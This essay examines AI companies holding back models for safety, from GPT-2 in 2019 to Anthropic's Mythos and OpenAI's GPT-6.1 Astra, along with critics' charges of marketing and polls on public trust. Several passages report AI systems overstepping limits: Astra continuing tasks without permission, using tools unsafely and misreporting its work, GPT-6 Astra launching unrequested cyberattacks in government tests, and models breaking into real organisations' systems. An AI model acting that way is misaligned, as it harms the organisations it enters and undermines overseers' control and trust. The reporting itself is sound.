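The low number of fixes has attracted more suspicion. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that by 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes. By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026), so the share known to be fixed had risen from 6% to 12%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the data fishy in June and objected that the company was asking people to trust it without the details.

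Slow repairs are a poor reason to doubt that the flaws exist. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and Anthropic reported that some had asked it to send fewer reports because they couldn't keep up. Stenberg and Mozilla, who had the staff to examine what they received, each confirmed flaws. But until Anthropic reports the rest of its findings, outsiders can't check most of them.

### Wider release and real-world harm

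Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and that it needed better safeguards before it could release models of that class widely. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough. On 2 June it said that it had "yet to develop" them and that, as far as it knew, the same was true of every other developer. About a week later it publicly released Fable 5, a related model with safeguards against misuse for hacking.

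Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes that sequence look odd. According to the statement, government bodies, outside organisations and Anthropic staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the company must have had the safeguards in some form on 2 June. Anthropic may have meant that they hadn't yet passed the tests, but a reader of that day's post would hardly have expected a public release the following week.

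The statement responded to a 12 June order in which the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had to shut both models off for everyone. It understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company objected that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that Fable, with its safeguards, posed risks comparable to those of models already on the market.

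Anthropic emphasised in April that its model was exceptional, but in June it stressed that the demonstrated ability was ordinary. These positions are compatible, because the June claim concerned a single technique used on a model with safeguards. However, by then the company had a product to get back on sale, which is a reason to give its reassurance less weight.

Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls on 30 June. Mythos 5 had already returned to trusted American organisations, and ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* attributes the wider return to tighter safeguards and an offer of more early access for the government. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as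 cybersecurity. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a broader programme, which has three levels of access and takes applications from security professionals.

The public therefore waited about two months for a related model with safeguards. That was long enough to help an organisation like Mozilla, which could fix its own code quickly, but it helped open-source projects much less. They had fixed only about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them when the company last published totals before Fable's release. If the safeguards had failed at that point, most of those flaws would still have been open to attack.

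Nobody can directly test whether releasing Mythos Preview publicly in April would have caused serious harm. If no disaster followed the restricted release, either the model was never very dangerous or the restrictions worked could be the explanation. GPT-5.5 provides a partial comparison because OpenAI released it to the public, and sceptics pointed out in June that no cyber catastrophe had followed. But GPT-5.5 was worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits, the skill that had improved most. Epoch AI still expected that if everyone had Mythos's abilities, developers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

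Anthropic's own accidents provide some evidence from real systems. One of the models that entered other organisations' computers during Anthropic's security tests appears to have been Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to hide what it had done. Unlike AISI's simulations, these break-ins affected real organisations, but they don't show how the models would fare against a company with strong defences.

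Anthropic credits Mythos Preview with helping a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5m. Criminal use is harder to measure because attackers have no reason to reveal which model found a flaw. Even a clear rise in break-ins would be difficult to trace to Mythos, a competing model or a cheap model inside a good scanner.

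## Holding back products for safety, and the backlash against large technology companies

Seven years before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and helped announce a model that OpenAI would not release. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and could continue a short prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs.

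OpenAI released a technical paper and a version of the model about 8% as large, but withheld the full trained model, the training code and the dataset. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It said it was "not sure" the decision was right and acknowledged that some other researchers could build the same thing. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, and in May it decided to release larger versions one at a time.

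| 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | Who could use the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI and a few journalists |
| May | 355 million | Selected research partners as well |
| August | 774 million | Anyone could download a copy by two graduates |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Everyone |

The two graduates were Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University and had never worked on language models. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted the code of a similar model called Grover and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset from links on Reddit. They used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google gave them free. According to WIRED, they published their copy two days after OpenAI reported on its staged release. They had emailed the GPT-2 paper's lead author beforehand but got no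 reply. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said their figures suggested that the copy was slightly weaker than the original.

OpenAI should have expected others to replicate GPT-2. The day after the February announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that a copy would cost about $50,000, or twice that with trial and error, and take at least a couple of months. Nobody published one until six months after the announcement. OpenAI knew of more than five other groups that had replicated the model, but none had released it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

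When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that people discussed misusing GPT-2 on online forums known for disinformation and organised hatred, but showed little technical understanding. The researchers who monitored these forums thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, so the warning itself may have given some people the idea. They couldn't observe criminal groups or states nearly as well, and they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

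However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. But readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, so by November OpenAI had little left to withhold.

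### Publicity stunt, closed science or sensible precaution

Howard wrote that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility. Many said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had held it back only to generate media hype. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, explained the suspicion. OpenAI had given journalists access to the model, stories about dangerous AI attract readers, and publicity probably brought the non-profit more donations. Lowe had been an intern at OpenAI and believed its stated reasons, but he conceded that outsiders had to take the company at its word.

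Other critics were more worried about science. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that journalists had tried the full model while academics could not, and that OpenAI had listed possible dangers without rigorously assessing them. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it, because nobody could issue a fix for fake news and OpenAI had set no date for a full release. Cohen said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting text that such models had written, so withholding it slowed people working on detection more than people trying to copy the model.

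The graduates' work did prove useful. Their version of the dataset was still getting almost 500,000 downloads a month four years later, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient article *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried more about short fake comments than long fake articles, which GPT-2 wrote unconvincingly. Lobbyists already paid people to pose as ordinary citizens online, and a program could write endless variations of such comments for almost nothing. He expected someone to copy the model within months, but thought the delay would give lawmakers time to respond. Howard thought that a sudden release would have left people no time to prepare, but that withholding the model wouldn't stop a foreign government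 with $100,000 to spend on swaying an election.

One way to separate objections to the model from distrust of the company is to ask whether the objections would still apply if a university had made the same decision. Hugh Zhang's argument in The Gradient's *OpenAI* would. He pointed out that GPT-2's showpiece story gave its unicorns four horns, and argued that society had coped with faked photographs by learning to doubt them. He also said that OpenAI's reputation was good enough that nobody questioned its results. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release achieved little because the work was so easy to copy, which would be equally true of a university's model.

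Some of the other hostility would disappear. Lowe listed critics who saw OpenAI as a "holier-than-thou" outfit or as a vehicle for Elon Musk's ego, although as far as Lowe knew Musk had already left its board. He thought the word "Open" in the company's name and its outsized press coverage provoked a particular kind of hatred. EFF's position was in between. It distrusted private laboratories in general, because they already had commercial reasons to keep research secret and OpenAI had given them a respectable new one.

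The 2019 dispute over GPT-2 was mostly an argument among AI researchers, many of whom knew the people they were criticising. OpenAI was a small laboratory at the time, so the dispute was not really part of the backlash against large technology companies.

### Why the absence of harm settled little

The nine months without visible misuse could mean that the model was harmless or that the precaution worked. The same is true of the lack of visible misuse after the restricted release of Mythos Preview.

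Suppose a reader in February 2019 thought there was a 20% chance that the full model was dangerous. While OpenAI withheld it, even a dangerous model might have had only a 10% chance of causing noticeable harm, so a period without such harm would lower the reader's estimate only to about 18%. If a dangerous model that anyone could download had a 60% chance of causing noticeable harm, a second period without harm, after the model's release, would lower the estimate to about 8%. Withholding a model therefore limits the evidence about whether it needed to be withheld, and the more informative period began only when Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy in August.

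Later evidence supports the critics' view of GPT-2. Sam Altman has acknowledged that fears about the model were "misplaced", according to *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026), a BBC column on QOSHE. The announcement could still have been sincere. OpenAI said at the time that it was unsure, and an honest company that overestimated a new kind of risk would have done the same thing.

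Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later helped to found Anthropic, concluded that using imagined future risks to justify present policies is a big problem (quoted in Willison, 2024). He added that governments rarely give back powers, but he still stood by OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments should monitor AI's capabilities more systematically.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that it sometimes continued a task without asking permission and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. It was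 also less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to leave a job half finished. Jain said there was a trade-off between the two.

The suspicion that OpenAI was advertising its model's power fits this case badly. GPT-2 and Mythos Preview were supposedly dangerous because they were so good at something, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions and gave unreliable accounts of its own work, faults no customer wants. The decision to hold it back is also only modest evidence of public spirit, because a company that cared only about its customers might also have held back a model that misled them.

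Scrapping Astra 6.1 cost OpenAI the extra sales that the upgrade would have brought until a better one was ready. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier that month, and two smaller models had followed. A spokesperson said that more would come soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI also planned to use the same underlying model in later versions. The timing made the decision look more expensive, because OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic.

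On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model did this significantly more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Jackson adds that it often seemed to recognise it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI published no scores that would let outsiders compare the two versions of Astra, so they can't tell whether the company applied the same standard to both.

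Experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt a model's rollout but objected to the company making that decision itself. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University called the decision "great news" but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield University called it a small step and asked for government-led regulation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's found it peculiar that people were debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

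Jackson gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but thought it negligent to rely on any private company's judgement, especially OpenAI's. OpenAI had taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had got into a government health site, and it apologised for this on the day it confirmed the Astra decision. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that most of the recent accidents happened during OpenAI's internal testing, not among its customers. Keeping a model off the market doesn't make internal testing any safer, and OpenAI didn't say whether it would continue testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

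### The call to slow down

Two weeks earlier, on 12 September, Amodei had asked the whole industry for restraint in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what uncontrolled agents could do. He wanted AI's abilities to improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and said this did not mean stopping. He proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among the leading developers, and more international cooperation.

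*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Altman and Musk agreed the same day. Altman promised to let in evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. OpenAI had recently paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold.

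Some of these companies had less to lose by agreeing than others. Jackson says Musk's AI business is among those behind the leaders, and a trailing company has much to gain if the leaders slow down. But Meta was also behind, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed an industry-wide slowdown. In The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, he argued that companies already had strong incentives to make their systems safe. He said Meta had delayed an AI agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same.

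President Trump called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax" and, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of extinction as "doomsday narratives". David Sacks accepted that some caution was sensible but said the warnings were "becoming a panic" and the companies should manage any risks themselves.

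These three men were not hostile to large technology companies. Trump wanted American firms to stay ahead of China, Sacks is a technology investor, and Huang's company would sell fewer chips if its customers trained fewer models. Huang's reassurances therefore deserve as much suspicion as Amodei's warnings. They were also weaker than they sounded, because when he told CNBC that AI safety was an engineering problem, he added that everyone had to hope so, since otherwise it couldn't be solved.

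### Warnings as marketing

The BBC column observes that McDonald's never announces a burger too delicious to sell. A company that calls its model terrifyingly capable is also advertising it to investors and customers, and it faces no penalty if the danger never materializes. Critics can point out that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019 but released it within the year, that Anthropic made a similar claim about Mythos Preview in 2026, and that Amodei was an executive at both companies. He also called for a slowdown while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Even Altman has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

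Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, adds that people who see a technology as almost supernaturally dangerous come to feel that only its makers can protect them. The column also suggests that talk of apocalypse distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Researchers have tested this claim with surveys.

Most of this could be true even if the warning were accurate. In April, two prominent sceptics of how Anthropic presented its warning accepted much of the warning itself. The Standard quoted Sacks as saying that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics" but that the world had "no choice" but to take the threat from Mythos seriously. Alex Stamos, a security executive, joked about Anthropic's "marketing schtick" and predicted that AI agents would soon be fighting each other over computer networks. Outside tests later confirmed Anthropic's claim that Mythos was much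 better at building exploits, though they did not confirm everything in the announcement.

### Warnings as a bid for favourable rules

Sacks made a more serious accusation in October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. (Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.)

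If complying with a safety law costs every developer $20m a year, a company with $10bn in revenue spends 0.2% of it on compliance and a company with $100m spends 20%. The large company could sincerely dislike the paperwork and still benefit from the law, because some of its smaller rivals would close.

The slowdown plan provided stronger grounds for this accusation than Sacks had in 2025. Amodei asked for exemptions from antitrust law so that the leading developers could coordinate. Regulators normally suspect a cartel when competitors agree to improve their products more slowly. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported deliberate pacing but warned that a handful of companies must not end up in control. Altman said that the industry could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI supported the plan only to get either.

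The companies' record on safety laws is mixed. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta fought a California bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed binding safety rules, as The Obsolete Newsletter recounts. Their opposition is evidence against the accusation that they wanted regulation as a barrier against smaller rivals. Anthropic supported a milder California law in 2025, but the heaviest duties in that law apply only to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, so it does little to hold back start-ups. A company might still act out of self-interest by opposing strict rules and supporting mild ones that it already follows, in the hope that the mild ones will satisfy the public. Anthropic's support for the 2025 law fits that motive about as well as it fits sincere concern.

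### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of the companies reply that the warnings predate the products. Writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky were worrying about superhuman AI before any of today's leading developers existed. Altman called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. So marketing departments did not invent the danger, but a company can still exploit an existing fear. One reader of The Obsolete Newsletter thought Altman's conduct was consistent with talking up the risk of extinction to win support for OpenAI, then playing it down once that became more advantageous.

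The same newsletter makes a stronger argument, based on who doesn't give warnings. In late 2024 nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only one of their current leaders who had explicitly said that AI might wipe out humanity. Jeff Bezos had called the idea "overhyped", and Huang had compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value had risen about eightfold in two years without such warnings. If frightening people were generally a good way to sell AI, more of these executives would presumably have tried it. It might still suit a young company with a reputation for caution and a need for investors, which describes Anthropic better than Amazon.

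Holding back a product also costs money because it can drive users away, and some threatened to leave OpenAI. Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and OpenAI would have noticed those signs before it cancelled a launch. This weakens the theory that its announcement was a ploy to attract investors, although the company may have lost little money.

The best reply is that people with nothing to sell give similar warnings. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, never joined a large technology company, and he warns that AI could cause human extinction. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told The Indian Express that the companies' work "could kill us all", and he wanted an indefinite international moratorium, which would ruin the companies. Employees are less independent, because people who believe that AI is enormously powerful are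 more likely to take jobs building it. But some have warned at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up a large amount of OpenAI equity in 2024 to stay free to criticise the company.

Warnings from departing employees are not always straightforward evidence. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after about four months and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He told Fox News that no third parties were involved, but RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) reported that a communications firm with ties to the AI safety movement had worked with him. His warning was therefore less spontaneous than it first appeared, though the conservative site acknowledged that this didn't prove his predictions wrong.

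### The complaint that restraint is too weak

Other critics take the warnings at face value and ask why the companies keep building. One of them, Krueger, told The Indian Express that even regulation would not be enough, and that people need to stop building more powerful AI.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that a company that truly believed its product might destroy humanity would have to stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that a company that didn't believe this was frightening millions of people for its shareholders' benefit. He called the practice "doom trolling" and compared it to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames but continuing to sell them because other carmakers were less careful.

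Newport leaves out the possibility that a company could sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, that others will build it anyway, and that the outcome will be better if careful people are in front. If Ford stopped making trucks, fewer trucks would catch fire, but if Anthropic stopped developing AI, its competitors might build the same systems a few months later. However, any developer can use this defence, including a reckless one, and it doesn't specify when a company should stop. Amodei came close to admitting this in a January essay, which Quartz summarised as arguing that the prize was so great that nobody inside the race could be trusted to slow it down.

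### What each reading predicts

These readings can overlap, since a company may contain both worried researchers and an opportunistic sales team. But they do lead to different expectations.

| Reading | What it predicts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Warnings peak when companies need money, and shrink when outsiders test them | Mixed on timing; the main claim about Mythos held up |
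| Regulatory capture | Companies back rules that hurt smaller rivals | Mostly wrong so far, apart from the request for antitrust exemptions |
| Sincere concern | Companies accept real losses, and independent experts agree with them | Many experts agree, but the losses have been modest |
| Sincere but weak restraint | Companies hold back single products and give way when competition gets expensive | They have held back single products; the rest is harder to show |

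The timing of the warnings only partly fits the theory that they are marketing. In 2023 and 2024, as OpenAI moved closer to profitability, Altman stopped talking about extinction and promised "the best world ever". Amodei published a long and hopeful essay in October 2024, when Anthropic was raising money, which is hard to explain if fear attracts investors. But in 2026 both men returned to warnings while their companies were preparing to sell shares, as the marketing theory would predict. The summer's accidents are another possible explanation, and they might also explain why Nadella, who was "not at all worried" about human-level AI in 2023, supported pacing in 2026. Since the accidents and the share offerings came in the same few months, it is impossible to tell from the dates which explanation is right.

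The last reading in the table best fits what the companies did. OpenAI held back one version of Astra but kept selling another that had performed badly in government tests. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, then released a related model with safeguards about two months later. A company could do either in good faith. If it did, its warnings would be worth taking seriously as evidence of danger, but one withheld product would be little evidence of how long its restraint would last.

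### When critics attack both choices

Public criticism encourages restraint only if a company expects more of it for launching a dangerous product than for holding one back. Suppose that holding back a risky model would cost a company $100m in sales but earn it $40m in goodwill, while launching would cost it $80m in damaged reputation. Waiting has a net cost of $60m, so the company is $20m better off if it waits. Now suppose that critics call the delay a stunt, so that it earns no goodwill and costs $30m in reputation. Waiting now costs $130m, so the company launches, even though critics would punish a reckless launch as harshly as before.

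Some of the reaction to GPT-2 was of this kind. Lowe mentions a researcher who argued that DeepMind had behaved more responsibly with WaveNet, a program that imitates human speech, because it released its results without mentioning ethics. Lowe feared that students who saw famous researchers joke about OpenAI's caution would learn to dismiss the whole subject.

There is little sign that the mockery discouraged other developers from withholding models in 2019. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover. Hugging Face kept some of its models private, and the start-up AI21 released only a small version of its text generator. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, approved of OpenAI's gradual release and questioned only "all the fanfare".

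Developers showed more restraint in 2026, after critics had ridiculed the Mythos announcement. OpenAI cancelled a launch and paused training, and Meta delayed an agent. But the summer's accidents gave every developer a new reason for caution, so this doesn't show that ridicule is harmless. There might have been more restraint without it. The reaction to GPT-6.1 Astra was also kinder than one would expect if the backlash were indiscriminate. RedState, which was suspicious of Coxon's publicity, praised OpenAI for leaving "a product on the table". The clearest penalty came from customers who wanted the new model and talked of switching to another company, which had nothing to do with hostility to big technology companies.

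A developer that expects harsh criticism whatever it announces can also hold a product back without telling anyone. It avoids being accused of a publicity stunt, but the public gets no warning and other developers don't learn what went wrong. Outsiders can't count these cases, or the launches that went ahead because managers thought caution would only get them mocked. Internal records might reveal either, but none that are public show a company abandoning restraint for fear of ridicule.

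## Surveys: whom the public believes about AI risk

Most of the people who dismissed the companies' warnings as a stunt were researchers, politicians or columnists. Polls of the wider public in September 2026, in the days after Amodei called for a slowdown, found that most Americans were worried about AI and thought its makers were doing too little about the danger. But in the only poll that covered whether warnings from inside the industry were sincere, more people thought the warnings were sincere than thought they were marketing.

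### The autumn polls

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of American adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from seriously harming society. Pollsters questioned 1,277 people online over the four days to 20 September, and the margin of error was 3 percentage points. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% had followed the news of the companies' call for a slowdown. Of those polled, 55% thought slowing down was a good thing and 13% thought it was a bad thing.

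CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people tended not to think AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about what people would do with the models. Very few wanted to stop AI completely.

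*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In the poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though about 4 in 10 trusted neither political party on AI.

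Public First, a London firm working for Politico, asked 2,064 American adults about the risk of extinction from AI between 13 and 15 September. The margin of error was 2.2 points, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. If these 63% see at least a moderate risk and 73% of Americans think the companies have done too little, the two groups add up to 136%, so at least 36% must hold both views, and probably more do.

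### Four meanings of trust

People who say they don't trust AI companies may mean that they dislike the companies, doubt the companies will act responsibly, disbelieve their reassurances, or disbelieve their warnings. Somebody who dislikes Anthropic may still believe it when it admits that its model broke into someone else's computers.

TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 50% for Big Tech and 64% for social media companies. American voters made a sharper distinction in a survey described in Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). They viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by 20 points on average, but Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively, by 20 to 42 points. In the United States,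 at least, the backlash against technology companies seems to have largely spared the older large ones.

Popularity did little to convince voters that a company was careful. In the same survey, 59% named none of the eight companies or were unsure when asked which they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google came first with 10%, although 54% had named it as the leader for online search. The 59% includes people who were undecided, so it overstates outright distrust.

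The polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline from 2 to 4 May 2026, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. It released the results with Veleonis, a consultancy. Both firms sell advice on public opinion, so they gain if AI companies are worried about it.

CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", as quoted in Wilkins's *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (2026). Most respondents distrusted each of the nine executives listed. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* reports that about 76% distrusted Dario Amodei and about 70% distrusted Jensen Huang, who dismisses talk of extinction. Amodei's years of warnings about AI had evidently not persuaded most young people that he would act responsibly.

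Many of the young respondents may not have known who Amodei was. The published results leave no room for "don't know", since 35% trusted Satya Nadella and the other 65% distrusted him. Young people distrusted Amodei slightly more than Mark Zuckerberg, but voters of all ages in the May survey viewed Zuckerberg far more negatively, by a net 66 points compared with 33 for Amodei. The ranking therefore depends a good deal on the question and on who answers it.

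Pollsters don't seem to have published any poll asking whether people believe a company when it says a particular risk is low. Many of the 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll presumably wouldn't. But a person could think a company does too little about safety and still accept its statement that this year's model can't help anyone build a weapon.

The Politico poll asked about warnings most directly. It asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany) whether employees of AI laboratories really believe that "AI will kill us all" or whether their warnings are a marketing strategy. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that people in all six countries leaned towards thinking the warnings sincere. In the United States, Donald Trump's voters were more likely than Kamala Harris's to call them marketing.

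An employee who resigns in protest has less to gain from a warning than a chief executive who is about to sell shares, but nobody seems to have asked the same question about executives. The question also offered only two answers, and neither allowed for a speaker who is sincere but wrong, or who is sincere and also welcomes the publicity.

YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question poll of 13 November, asked about the people in charge of major AI companies. But the words "in general" encourage respondents to give one rating for everything those leaders do and say. A respondent who thinks Sam Altman exaggerates the danger and one who thinks he hides it could both give the lowest rating.

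### Why people share the fears of companies they distrust

People can believe a warning without trusting the company that gives it. If a chemical company announced that its plant might poison the town and then kept the plant running, the neighbours could distrust the company because they believed the warning. The 73% who want AI companies to do more may be reasoning this way.

The combination of fear and distrust is at least three years old. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported on a July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. In the survey, 86% believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate it. Some of the fear has little to do with what companies say. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, mentioned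 the film *Terminator* and driverless lorries that might take his job.

According to IPS Journal, most people can't assess safety claims about machine learning, so they rely on their opinion of the institutions that develop and regulate it. The share of Americans who thought genetically modified food was safe fell from 37% in 2014 to 27% in 2020, though roughly 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe.

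That explains why people resist reassurances from institutions they distrust, but not why they would accept a warning from one. People who discounted everything from AI companies would have no reason to call employees' warnings sincere. Perhaps people give more weight to statements that seem to hurt the speaker's employer, as courts do under the hearsay rule. Or they may accept whatever fits their existing fears.

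Frightening the public may hurt AI companies commercially. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) called the portrayal of AI as dangerous a "scary pitch to consumers" and cited an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively. The poll doesn't show how much the executives contributed to that low figure.

### Experiments on warnings

Unlike polls, experiments can show how a warning affects the people who hear it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. They ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Half of the May participants were British and half were American, and all the others were American.

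One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, or how large its impact would be, though not every study used all three ratings.

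The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
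|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen, 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the February rise remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several effects. The 0.42-point fall in May narrowly missed significance, and by itself it would support the charge of distraction. But the larger June experiment found no such fall, and its results are hard to reconcile with a true drop of more than about 0.2 points. There could still be an effect only among British readers. In June, people in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

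These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about governments and newspapers, since a legislature has limited time and may have to choose between issues that a person can worry about at once. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained of this kind of distraction in Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, saying that existential risk was crowding out subjects such as military AI.

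Hoes and Gilardi varied only the content of their messages, so they couldn't test whether a warning is less persuasive when it comes from someone who sells the product. A study described in *Paper Summary* used different messengers. Ten groups of 50 Americans or Dutch people saw different media items about AI and human extinction, including a video of Elon Musk and a CNN item on Stephen Hawking. The share of people who became more aware of the risk ranged from 26% to 64% and averaged 40%.

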